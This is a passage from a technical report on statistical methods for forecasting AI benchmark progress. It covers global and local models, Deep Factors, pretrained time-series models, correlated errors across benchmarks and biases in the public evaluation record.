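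new error < fitted error + √((ln M + ln(2/δ))/(2NK))

M is the number of choices available to the method. A global method picks one function for all the series, so M is the number of candidate functions. A local method picks one for each series, so M is the product of the number of candidates for each series. With 100 candidates per series, M is 10,000 for two series and 10^80 for 40.

If each of the 40 series counts as six observations and δ is 0.05, the square-root term is 0.63 for the local method and 0.13 for a global method with the same 100 candidates. With a million candidates, the global method's term is still only 0.19. A global method can therefore be far more complex than any one local model and still have less risk of overfitting. However, its fitted error may be higher, and a better bound does not guarantee a better forecast, so Montero-Manso and Hyndman treat the comparison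 as a heuristic.

The bound also assumes the series are independent, but AI benchmarks are not, since one strong model can set records on dozens of them at once. Montero-Manso and Hyndman say global methods lose their performance guarantees under heavy dependence, although forecasters can still try them.

Short benchmark histories also limit how many past values a global model can use. If each past value needs one parameter, a global model that uses 120 past values is as complex as 40 local models that use three each. But a benchmark with six records can supply at most five past values to predict the sixth.

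### Experiments with simple global models

To test these ideas, Montero-Manso and Hyndman used deliberately simple global models. The simplest is one linear equation, fitted to all the series by least squares, that predicts the next value of any series from its recent values. They compared it with standard local methods, including exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, and ARIMA, which predicts from a series' past values and errors.

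On 617 monthly series from the first M forecasting competition, a single linear equation with 25 past values, shared across the series, beat every local method. It has 25 parameters, while the local ARIMA models have about 1,600 in total. On the 23,000 yearly series of the fourth competition, an equation with 24 coefficients would have come second. On 1,428 monthly series from the third competition, the linear model never caught up with the local methods, though a small deep network came close.

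Similarity between the series does not explain these results. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman randomly divided each competition dataset into ten groups and fitted a separate equation to each group, accuracy improved in most cases, even though the series within a group were no more alike than before. The local methods usually fitted past data better than the global ones but lost more accuracy on new data.

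The dataset most like AI data had 72 series, and the real series had 23 to 69 values each. On this dataset, the global linear model beat two of the three local methods but lost to the third, exponential smoothing.

Short memory was a bigger problem. In another test, the global models predicted the next value of each of the 100,000 series in the fourth competition from only the last 12 values. The table shows the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the average error divided by the average error of a naive forecast on past data. Lower is better.

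| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Local ARIMA | 0.762 |
| Local exponential smoothing | 0.764 |
| Global linear model | 0.928 |
| Global deep network | 0.815 |
| Separate deep network for each frequency (yearly, monthly and so on) | 0.763 |
| Global deep network with added features | 0.760 |

The global network matched the local methods only after it received extra information, such as whether a series was yearly or monthly. Most AI benchmarks have fewer than 12 records, so a global model would probably need similar information. The most useful addition may be each benchmark's maximum score. Forecasters often rescale each series before fitting a global model, but this can hide an upper limit. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of road occupancy, which cannot exceed 1. After rescaling, a nearly full road can look the same as a half-empty one.

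### What the M4 and M5 competitions showed

The M4 competition covered 100,000 series and 61 methods, according to Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M4 Competition*. The 48,000 monthly series had a median of 202 past observations, as Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) report in *Foundation or Formula?*

Slawek Smyl of Uber won the M4 competition with a hybrid of exponential smoothing formulas and a recurrent neural network, according to Uber's *M4 Forecasting Competition*. The network processes a series in order and keeps a running summary of it. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and Their Far-Reaching Contributions to the Theory and Practice* reports that Smyl's method was nearly 10% more accurate than the competition's benchmark, a combination of simple methods. The runner-up, from a team that included Montero-Manso and Hyndman, combined eight methods,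 using weights that an algorithm learned from tests on held-out data.

Both methods learned from many series but kept some parts specific to each series. M4's six pure machine-learning entries all did worse than the benchmark, and only one beat a naive forecast. M4 is therefore good evidence for combining learning across series with local statistical models, but much weaker evidence for using neural networks alone.

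M4 also asked for 95% intervals. The University of Nicosia says the two most accurate methods were the first it knew of to get these intervals right, and that earlier methods had considerably underestimated uncertainty. The university gives no coverage rates. Ebrahim and colleagues later measured the coverage of other methods' 80% intervals on 1,000 of the monthly series. Coverage was 78% for ARIMA and 72% for Theta, a simple method that extends a smoothed level along a trend.

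Participants in the M5 competition had to forecast 42,840 series of Walmart unit sales 28 days ahead. The series ranged from single products in single stores to totals for whole groups, and the initial training data covered 1,913 days. Most M4 series were unrelated, but *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) says that the M5 series were highly correlated, so participants could use cross-series learning. Montero-Manso and Hyndman report that boosted decision trees, another kind of global model, did very well in M5, especially with external information. The competition supplied data on prices, promotions and special events.

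*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021) describes a parallel contest that required forecasts of nine quantiles for each series. It was a harder test of uncertainty than M4 because it included sales totals. If a method treats the errors for different products as independent when they tend to move together, its intervals for total sales will be too narrow. The same problem arises when combining AI benchmarks into a forecast of the frontier.

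M5 had much more data, though. Its 3,049 products in ten stores produced up to 58 million daily values at the lowest level alone.

### From DeepAR to Deep Factors

DeepAR, which Amazon researchers introduced in 2017, is a widely used global model for probabilistic forecasting that trains one recurrent network on all the series. At each step, the network outputs a probability distribution for the next value. To forecast further ahead, DeepAR draws a value from that distribution, feeds it back in as if it were an observation, and repeats. Many simulated paths together make up the predictive distribution.

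DeepAR simulates each series separately. Wang, Smola and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Factors for Forecasting*, say such networks cannot handle hidden causes that affect several series, such as an advertising campaign that raises demand for many products. They propose a model that divides each series into a common part and a local part.

The division rests on a theorem about exchangeable series, whose order doesn't matter. If z_i,t is the value of series i at time t, the joint probability of all the series has the form

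p(z) = ∫ ∏_t [p(g_t | g_1, …, g_t−1) ∏_i p(z_i,t | z_i,1, …, z_i,t−1, g_t)] dg

In this formula, g is a hidden common series, and the individual series are independent of each other once g is known. The proof starts from de Finetti's theorem, by which exchangeable quantities behave like independent draws from an unknown distribution. That distribution supplies g. The chain rule of probability then splits each series into steps, so that each value depends on g and the series' own past.

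De Finetti's theorem is exact only for an unlimited supply of exchangeable series, so it is a rougher approximation for 40 benchmarks than for 40,000 products. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that g is simple. Wang and colleagues note that the formula holds trivially if every g_t contains all of g, which wouldn't help in building a model. A second theorem covers series that are exchangeable only within groups. This may suit AI benchmarks better, since two mathematics benchmarks are more alike than a mathematics benchmark and a test of computer use.

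To obtain a model they can fit, Wang and colleagues assume that the common part consists of K factors, which recurrent networks produce. The underlying value of series i is

u_i,t = w_i1 g_1,t + … + w_iK g_K,t + r_i,t

Each series has its own weights w, which determine how strongly it follows each factor, and its own random part r. If there is one factor and it rises by 2 units in a year, a benchmark with a weight of 0.9 rises by 1.8 and one with a weight of 0.3 rises by 0.6, plus or minus their random parts. The observed value follows a distribution around u, such as a normal distribution for measurements or a Poisson distribution for counts.

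Wang and colleagues offer three choices for the local part.

The noise network is the simplest. It draws r_i,t from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and a second, smaller recurrent network sets the standard deviation at each time. The noise can grow or shrink over time, but an error at one time doesn't carry over to the next. If a benchmark score is above its expected path this month, the model's mean forecast for next month is still on the path.

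The state-space model lets deviations persist. Each series has a hidden state h, here a level and a trend, which changes according to

h_t = F h_t−1 + q ε_t

The matrix F describes how the level and trend carry over from one time step to the next. ε_t is a random shock, and q determines how much it changes each of them. The local part r is a weighted sum of the level and trend. Because the shocks accumulate, forecasts become less certain further ahead.

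A Gaussian process models the local part as a random curve whose values at any set of dates have a joint normal distribution. A kernel function sets how strongly the values at two dates are correlated, usually so that nearby dates have similar values. Gaussian processes can handle irregular dates, which would be useful for AI releases. However, *Deep Factors with Gaussian Processes for Forecasting* (Maddix, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses a common kernel for which the correlation fades as dates get further apart and the uncertainty stops growing far from the data.

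If the observations are normally distributed, each of the three choices gives an exact formula for the probability of a series. Training adjusts the networks, weights and local parameters to maximise the product of these probabilities. Other distributions need an extra network to approximate the hidden values. For benchmark scores, a forecaster would have to either use this approximation or convert the scores to log-odds.

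### How Deep Factors performed

Wang and colleagues tested the version with a noise network on four hourly datasets. They trained on only one week of data (168 observations per series) to imitate products with little sales history. The comparison included DeepAR, MQ-RNN (a network that predicts quantiles directly) and Prophet (a Bayesian model that fits each series separately). The table shows the error of the median forecast over the next 72 hours, as a fraction of the average observed value.

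| Data | Series | Deep Factors | DeepAR | MQ-RNN | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 370 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Road traffic | 963 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| New York taxi pick-ups | 140 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Uber pick-ups | 114 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Deep Factors won all four comparisons, but DeepAR did better on the Uber data over 24 hours. Some of the advantage comes from the settings, because Wang and colleagues did not tune any of the methods for the main comparison. When they tuned DeepAR on the electricity data and gave it a larger network, its error fell from 0.22 to 0.12. It then had a slightly lower loss than Deep Factors at the 90th percentile, although Deep Factors used far fewer parameters.

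The choice of local part made little difference to the median forecast. In 50 runs on the electricity data, the average 24-hour error was 0.144 with the noise network and 0.153 with the state-space model. Maddix and colleagues tested the Gaussian process version on the electricity and traffic data, where it also beat DeepAR and Prophet. Their DeepAR had an error of 0.13 on the 24-hour electricity task, but Wang and colleagues later got 0.27 with a DeepAR network of the same size (one layer of 50 units). Differences this large between training runs make it hard to attribute the gains to the factor structure alone.

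Neither set of tests reports coverage. Both measure quantile loss, a scoring rule, at only the 50th and 90th percentiles.

### A common future shock

In the theorem, the common series g is random and the integral averages over all the values it might take, but the factors in the fitted model are deterministic, so each has a single future path after training. All the randomness comes from local parts that are independent of each other. Deep Factors can therefore model an unexpected change on one benchmark, but not one that raises or lowers all of them together.

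Such surprises account for much of the uncertainty about AI. A new training method can improve performance on most benchmarks within months, and a shortage of chips could slow progress on all of them. If Ho and colleagues had extrapolated the frontier in September 2024, just as the first reasoning models arrived, they would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed.

Suppose that over a year a common shock with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds moves 40 benchmarks, and that each benchmark also has an independent shock with the same standard deviation. All have a weight of 1. The true standard deviation of the forecast error is then 0.71 for one benchmark and 0.51 for the average of all 40. The average's error stays close to 0.5 because averaging cancels most of the independent shocks but doesn't reduce the common one.

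The forecast from a deterministic factor depends on how the network handled past common shocks. If the network followed a smooth trend, the local parts absorbed those shocks as noise. The interval for each benchmark then has the right width, but the model treats the 40 errors as independent and gives their average a standard deviation of only 0.11. An 80% interval for the average would contain the outcome 22% of the time. Tests that score each series separately, like those of Wang and colleagues, cannot detect this error.

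A flexible network may instead fit the past common shocks closely, leaving only the local shocks in the local parts. Then even the 80% intervals for single benchmarks are too narrow, containing the outcome 64% of the time. The 80% intervals for the average contain it only 16% of the time.

A stochastic factor would correct this. In its simplest form, the factor changes by an average amount μ at each step plus a random shock ε_t:

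g_t = g_t−1 + μ + ε_t

To forecast, the model simulates one future path for g, applies it to every benchmark, adds a separate local deviation to each, and then repeats with a new path. The benchmarks rise and fall together within each simulation, so the common uncertainty does not average out. Economists have long used dynamic factor models of this kind, usually assuming that the data are normally distributed and that their statistical properties are stable over time.

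Wang and colleagues chose deterministic factors because stochastic ones take a lot of computation. When the factors are stochastic, every series contains some information about g, so the model cannot process the series separately and has to update the common and local parts together, by simulation or approximation. Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by letting g_t depend directly on the previous observations of all the series.

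They were concerned with collections of up to millions of series, but for the 59 benchmarks in the current ECI, a model with a stochastic factor can run on an ordinary computer. The harder problem is estimating the size of the common shocks. The index contains no models from before 2023, so it covers only about four yearly changes in the frontier. With four changes and an unknown average, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of yearly shocks runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. Adding benchmarks makes the measurement of each change more precise but doesn't add years. Monthly steps would provide more changes, but they contain little information about shifts that last for years.

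### How AI's record compares

The main network in Wang and colleagues' tests has roughly 11,000 parameters, plus ten weights for each series. Their smallest dataset, the Uber pick-ups, which they presented as a test with limited data, has about 19,000 training observations. Zhu's collection of AI results, one of the largest in use, has 4,605 scores. If each of 59 benchmarks has six record-setting scores, a forecaster who keeps only those has about 350.

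AI data also contain less repetition. A week of hourly electricity data shows seven daily cycles for each of 370 customers, so the network can learn the daily cycle and use it to predict the next day. Frontier AI progress has no such cycle, and every benchmark covers part of the same history.

Adding inputs such as training compute reduces the usable data further. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record for 62 selected AI models. Training compute was available for 43 and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven had both. None of the 35 open-weight models had a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate. The gaps follow developers' disclosure practices, so a forecasting model that treats them as random may be biased.

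Revisions to a benchmark can also create false patterns. Costa compared the seven AI models with time horizons under both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's task suite. A doubling under the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 under the new one, although the 95% interval runs from about 2.0 to 2.6. If a forecaster joined results from the two versions into one series, a flexible global model could fit the change of scale as faster progress.

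### Pretrained time-series models

Pretrained models seem to offer a way around the shortage, because they learn their parameters from other data and can forecast a new series without further training. The best-known families are Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai. The first Chronos models convert a series into tokens and predict the next token, as a language model does. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* describes how the newer Chronos-2 (2025) can also use related series as context, which is a form of pooling at forecast time.

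No published study appears to test Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai or any similar model on AI capability series. The closest work collects forecasts from language models, so it provides little evidence about models trained on time series. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the language models all predicted further gains on AI benchmarks in 2026 and 2027, but the size of the predicted gains varied considerably. They agreed that GPQA Diamond would approach its ceiling but disagreed much more about Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test.

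Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes and compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter model that Google released in August 2026 and trained on more than a trillion data points. Over 12 steps, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and series length. Every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best method's in at least one case, mostly when it had too little data to estimate a seasonal pattern. These results are only a rough guide to AI benchmarks, because even the shortest series had 24 points, several times as many as a typical benchmark has records.

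One of the nine processes was logistic growth, the usual shape of a benchmark's score over time. In a longer test, the series had levelled off near 200 when the forecast began. TimesFM-3 predicted a fall to 128 over the next 48 steps, and Chronos-2 predicted a fall to 146. Repeating the last value was far more accurate than either. A benchmark's record score cannot fall, so a forecaster could rule out such declines, but the result shows that pretrained models don't reliably predict that a series will stay near its ceiling.

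The uncertainty estimates were also uneven. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 80% to 83% of outcomes averaged over the nine processes, depending on series length, but coverage for individual combinations of process and length ranged from 58% to 92%. A forecaster who doesn't know which process AI progress resembles cannot rely on the average.

Pretrained models can also fail on data unlike their training data. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied Chronos and Moirai to recordings of mouse brain activity. Both transferred poorly at first, and Chronos became competitive only after further training on the recordings, which had about 31,000 time steps of training data in an average session. If AI capability series are just as unlike the models' original training data, they would have far too few data points for similar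 further training.

Another risk is that a model extends recent movements too far. Ebrahim and colleagues used TimesFM-3 and classical methods to forecast 101 economic series over a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data ended. TimesFM-3's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the classical methods, but its average error was higher than ARIMA's because it extended a few recent movements much too far. The same behavior would produce large errors after a burst of AI progress.

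### A smaller design for AI data

A model for AI capability can keep the common and local parts of Deep Factors and replace the neural networks with a few equations. For AI model m, released in month t and tested on benchmark j, one such design is

G_t = G_t−1 + μ + ε_t

d_j,t = ρ d_j,t−1 + ζ_j,t

score = c_j + (1 − c_j)σ(α_j(G_t − a_m + d_j,t − D_j))

G is the frontier, which grows by μ a month on average and also moves with the common shocks ε. The term a_m ≥ 0 is how far an AI model is behind the frontier when it comes out. With this term, results from weaker models can be used to estimate the benchmarks without lowering the estimate of the frontier.

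The local deviation d_j,t measures how much better or worse AI models are temporarily doing on a benchmark than their general capability implies, perhaps because developers have focused on that skill. With ρ between 0 and 1, the deviation fades over time unless new shocks ζ renew it. If individual benchmarks have too few scores to estimate it, a group such as all mathematics benchmarks can share one deviation.

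The last equation is the capability curve with slope α_j, difficulty D_j and guessing score c_j. It keeps every predicted score between the guessing level and 100%. A beta distribution can describe the noise around the curve, and hierarchical priors can stabilise the slopes of benchmarks with few scores. Only four parameters control how capability changes over time: μ, ρ and the standard deviations of the two kinds of shock.

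Suppose the frontier is expected to rise by 0.55 units next year, and the common and local shocks each have a yearly standard deviation of 0.2. A benchmark has a slope of 4, a guessing rate of zero and a current best score of 50%. If the frontier rises as expected and there are no local shocks, the score reaches 90%. Allowing only for local shocks gives an 80% interval of 76–96%. Adding the common shock widens the interval to 68–97%.

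The difference is much larger for several benchmarks together. With ten benchmarks like this one, the probability that all are still below 80% after a year is just over 1%. If the model treated the errors as independent but kept each benchmark's total uncertainty the same, that probability would be about one in two million.

The result depends heavily on the size of the common shocks, which four years of data hardly determine. The lower end of the 80% interval for a single benchmark is 73% if the shocks' yearly standard deviation is 0.12, and 48% if it is 0.4. The second figure is below the current score and, because a record cannot fall, would mean a year without progress on the benchmark. Both standard deviations are compatible with four yearly changes whose estimated standard deviation is 0.2, so the forecaster's prior for the standard deviation can affect the forecast more than another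 hundred scores would.

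## How much independent evidence many dependent series contain

Forty benchmarks contain far less than 40 times as much evidence about the pace of AI progress as one benchmark, because their estimated trends tend to be too high or too low together. Averaging does not remove an error they all share.

### Where the shared errors come from

The same AI models appear in almost every series. If an unusually strong model comes out just before a forecast, it sets records on dozens of benchmarks, and the estimated growth rate rises on all of them. Results from different developers are not fully independent either, because developers often adopt the same methods at about the same time, as they did with reasoning models.

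Benchmarks also overlap in content. According to Epoch AI, the ECI's 59 benchmarks include both the old and new versions of two parts of FrontierMath. Scores can also be strongly correlated between benchmarks with different questions. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects.

One organisation may also produce many of the measurements. Epoch AI runs 13 of the ECI's benchmarks itself, so a flaw in its testing software could distort all 13.

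*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) measures the overlap among 54 benchmarks by repeatedly selecting the one least correlated with those already selected. After 12 selections, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which covers 84 AI models, 131 of 133 benchmarks correlate positively with a single general score.

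### The effective number of series

Suppose each of n benchmarks gives an estimate of the common growth rate. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n terms equal to σ² and n(n − 1) terms equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An average of n_eff independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of series:

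n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 40 benchmarks and a ρ of 0.7, the effective number of independent estimates is 40/28.3, or about 1.4. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 in log-odds per year, the average has a standard error of 0.42. A calculation that assumes independence gives 0.08, so its interval for the common trend is about five times too narrow, and its 80% interval would contain the true growth rate only 19% of the time.

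| ρ | Effective number, 10 series | Effective number, 40 series | Effective number, 1,000 series | With 40 series, interval too narrow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many benchmarks a forecaster adds. If the correlation varies between pairs of benchmarks, the formula still holds with the average correlation in place of ρ, as long as the errors have equal variances.

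The value of 0.7 is only an illustration. It resembles published correlations between benchmark scores, but those describe how scores vary across AI models, and much of that variation reflects real differences in capability. In the formula, ρ is the correlation between errors in the estimated trends, which is the share of the error variance that comes from common causes. For example, ρ is 0.5 if common and benchmark-specific shocks are equally large.

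Correlations between scores also depend on which AI models are in the sample. Across 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR, partly because larger models do better on both. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. A forecaster could estimate ρ more directly from the errors of past forecasts, but only a few years of AI forecasts exist. Even with a ρ of 0.3, 40 benchmarks would provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

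### What pooling still estimates well

Shared errors cancel when a forecaster compares benchmarks. If two estimated growth rates each have standard error σ and their errors have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). When σ is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.71 if the errors are independent but only 0.39 if ρ is 0.7. Dependent series can therefore show fairly precisely how much faster scores are rising on one benchmark than on another, while leaving the pace of the whole group uncertain.

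The same is true of benchmark difficulties and slopes on a common capability scale. The fit estimates them by comparing the scores of the same AI models on different benchmarks, so the estimates depend little on whether those models were unusually strong for their release dates. Pooling still helps with a benchmark that has only three scores, but 40 series do not provide 40 independent histories of AI progress, because they all share the same one.

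### An audit of the public record

Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis without strong assumptions. The resulting audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026, with 62 AI models, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections to benchmarks.

Only seven of these models had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon, because the two kinds of data mostly cover different models. Every open-weight model had a compute estimate, but none of the closed models released in 2026 did. A line through seven points cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better data or algorithms.

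The measurements also came from few sources. METR's time horizon work supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73.2%. Costa divides 1 by the sum of the sources' squared shares to get an effective number of sources of 1.85, although the record contains 16. METR's results share tasks and fitting choices, so they are not 52 independent replications.

The 73.2% figure depends on how Costa counts results. METR publishes a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of the 26 models it measured, which would account for all of METR's 52 results. Both horizons for a model come from the same fitted curve. Counting each pair once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45 results, or 58%, without adding another source.

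The percentages describe a selected sample, not AI evaluation as a whole. Costa chose models that were important or useful for linking compute to capability, so the many METR results are unsurprising. Costa also lists four known models that the sample leaves out. Epoch AI's benchmark collection has thousands of scores, and the share from each source would be different there. The audit also excludes private data, which may let developers forecast better than outsiders. The lack of overlap between compute and time horizons is harder to attribute to the selection, because METR had measured few open-weight models and closed developers rarely publish their compute.

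### Linking old and new versions of a benchmark

A series can continue across a change of benchmark only if some AI models have results on both versions. Costa fits a straight line to such models:

g(new score) = a + b × g(old score)

The function g sets the scale, for example the logarithm of a time horizon. If b is 1, the new version shifts every model's result by the same amount and the growth rate does not change. If b is 1.2, the same progress looks 20% faster on the new version.

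Costa's estimate of b between METR's old and new task suites is 1.21, equivalent to the factor of 2.3 per doubling mentioned earlier. METR found a similar change in its trend, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, although the two estimates use somewhat different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

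This result depends heavily on GPT-4. In METR's January 2026 figures, a line through the seven models with both horizons has a slope of 1.26. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope is 1.03, though five models are too few to rule out a real stretch in the scale. Costa left out one model at a time, using later figures, and got slopes from 1.13 to 1.28. That check can miss the influence of two closely related models, because at least one of them always remains in the data.

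Costa's other test compares MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. For the six models with scores on both, b is 0.98 on the log-odds scale, 1.31 with raw percentages and 1.98 with logarithms. The choice of scale determines whether the new benchmark appears to stretch progress. Log-odds suit scores that cannot exceed 100%, but no scale makes the two benchmarks equivalent, because MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options.

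With samples this small, the tests can reliably detect only large changes. Each had about an 80% chance of detecting a slope 25% away from 1. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models for METR's suites and 23 for the MMLU tests, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores. Costa also treats the old scores as exact. Random errors in them would normally pull the estimated slope towards zero, so METR's new suite could stretch the scale more than estimated.

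Costa recommends testing a planned set of models on both versions whenever a benchmark changes. The models should cover the full range of old scores and come from several families. Without such a set, a forecaster can estimate b along with the trend and include the uncertainty in b in the forecast.

### Why results are missing

Most statistical fits treat missing scores as missing by chance, but AI scores are usually missing for a reason. METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. It also re-estimated few models that were far from the frontier at release. Developers decide which of their results to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered.

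The harm from a missing score depends on why it is missing. If everyone expects a model to score about 95%, leaving out the result loses little information. Leaving out a disappointing score, however, makes the model look better than it is. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may select flattering results and that relying only on their reports could bias the ECI.

Suppose a developer tests a model on ten equally informative benchmarks and publishes the five on which it does best relative to its general capability. If the ten results imply capabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2 units, the published five overstate the model's capability by about 0.15 units on average, or three months of frontier progress. A constant overstatement would not affect the estimated growth rate. But if developers become more selective over time, capability will appear to grow faster than it really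 does.

Missing compute figures can also distort forecasts because a scaling law fitted only to models with known compute relies mostly on open-weight models. If closed developers get more capability from the same compute, the law will underestimate their models. Developers also rarely publish the size of frontier models, so *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses release date instead. Release date is always available, but it combines the effects of size, data and training methods.

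### Benchmarks written because models fail them

Benchmark designers look for tasks that current AI models cannot do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making new benchmarks hard enough that the best models score between 0.1% and 10%. Collections of results also tend to favour hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues explain that Epoch AI's collection prioritises benchmarks that models have not yet saturated.

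This selection makes sense for measuring the latest models, but it makes trends harder to estimate. Suppose AI models' ability at each kind of task temporarily differs from their general capability, with a standard deviation of 0.2 units. If a designer tries ten kinds of task and keeps the one on which models do worst, models will on average be 0.31 units weaker on that task than on a typical one. If developers then correct the weakness, scores will rise as much as they would from seven months of general progress.

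A pooled fit cannot easily separate this catching up from general progress. It may attribute some of the improvement to the later models' capabilities and some to the benchmark's slope or difficulty. Many new benchmarks can share this bias, so adding more does not average it out. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) shows that a benchmark's age is closely related to its difficulty for current models. At least one model family had scored 80% or more on nearly all the reasoning benchmarks released before 2025, while nearly all the unsolved ones were recent.

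A forecaster could reduce the bias by keeping some benchmarks fixed for years and adding others without first checking how models perform on them. The fixed benchmarks would need a wide range of difficulty to avoid saturation.

### Whether the 2024 acceleration is an artefact

The ECI frontier and METR's time horizons both seem to have started growing faster in 2024. Epoch AI describes the two results as consistent. But their agreement is weaker evidence if a change in the benchmarks could have produced both.

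The apparent acceleration could be an artefact of a change in the mix of tasks. Many benchmarks introduced around that time test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the main strengths of reasoning models. As these benchmarks entered the index, the general capability score came to depend more on those skills. The newest models' scores would then have risen faster even if average progress across all skills had been steady.

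METR's tasks could have had a similar effect. The shortest ones require a single action, while the longer ones require many steps. If steps succeed independently, raising the reliability of each step from 98% to 99% increases the success rate on a 50-step task from 36% to 61%, but adds only one percentage point on a one-step task. METR fits one curve to both kinds of task, so progress can look faster once the estimates depend mainly on the longer tasks.

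Shrinkage can add to a false acceleration. A gain in capability equals the gain in log-odds divided by the benchmark's slope. Suppose newer benchmarks have steeper slopes than older ones, and a newer one has a true slope of 3. If pooling pulls the estimate down to 2.5, a gain of 1.5 in log-odds looks like 0.6 units of capability instead of 0.5. Pooling would also raise the estimated slopes of older benchmarks, making earlier progress look slower.

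Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) argues that the acceleration is real. It fits several possible trends to early data and compares how well they predict later results. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the results favoured an acceleration, and separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models made the best predictions. The main conclusions also held when the analysis used only major releases, or when it filled in daily values so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

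There is also a plausible cause, because the first reasoning models came out at about the time the trend changed.

The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. This result fits both explanations. Using a single benchmark avoids the artefact from changing the mix of benchmarks, but it would also miss a real acceleration in skills the benchmark doesn't measure. WeirdML has only about a year of results before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a general acceleration.

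The three positive results are less independent than they look, because they share many AI models and the current ECI includes METR's time horizons and several of the mathematics benchmarks. The mathematics index is still good evidence against the simplest version of the artefact argument, since a shift from other subjects towards mathematics cannot explain a faster trend within mathematics. However, a shift towards steeper or more reasoning-heavy mathematics problems could explain it.

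A real acceleration in mathematics and coding is therefore more likely than an artefact alone, but the evidence that all skills accelerated equally is weak. Refitting the ECI with only benchmarks released before 2024 would be a useful test. If the acceleration remained, changes in later benchmarks could not explain it, but it might also disappear just because the older benchmarks have saturated.

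### Modelling the dependence

A forecasting model can represent the common causes of error directly. A shared random shock to the frontier, which the deterministic factors of Deep Factors lack, moves all the benchmarks together. Smaller groups of scores need their own terms. For AI model m from developer d, tested by source s on benchmark b in domain k, one version is

log-odds of expected score = α_b(C_m − D_b) + r_dk + q_s

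The term r_dk is how much better or worse a developer's models do in a given domain than their general capability implies. It makes the residuals correlated for scores from the same developer and domain. The source effect q_s accounts for differences in testing methods. Partial pooling can keep both terms small where data are scarce.

Epoch AI's current ECI does not use the developer's identity, and it treats each benchmark's noise as independent from one AI model to the next. Suppose a model has six scores, all on coding benchmarks, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. The six scores then contain about as much information as 1.7 independent scores, so an interval that treats them as independent is about half as wide as it should be.

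Source effects are only measurable where sources overlap. If two organisations test the same AI models on the same benchmark, the difference between their scores helps to estimate q_s. If only one organisation runs a benchmark, the organisation's effect can't be separated from the benchmark's difficulty. An outside group would have to repeat some of METR's measurements to show how much of the time horizon trend depends on METR's own tasks and methods.

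### Resampling groups of results

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing from the data with replacement and redoing the fit. Suppose 20 AI models have ten scores each, and the errors in each model's scores have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 scores contain as much information about the average as 36 independent ones. Drawing scores one at a time would separate scores that share an error and make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. Drawing whole AI models with all their scores would keep the shared errors intact.

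The right group depends on the error:

| What to draw | Shared error that this keeps |
|---|---|
| Whole AI models | A model's unusual strength across benchmarks |
| Whole model families | Strengths shared by related releases |
| Whole benchmarks or task families | Unrepresentative questions or tasks |
| Whole sources | One evaluator's settings and mistakes |

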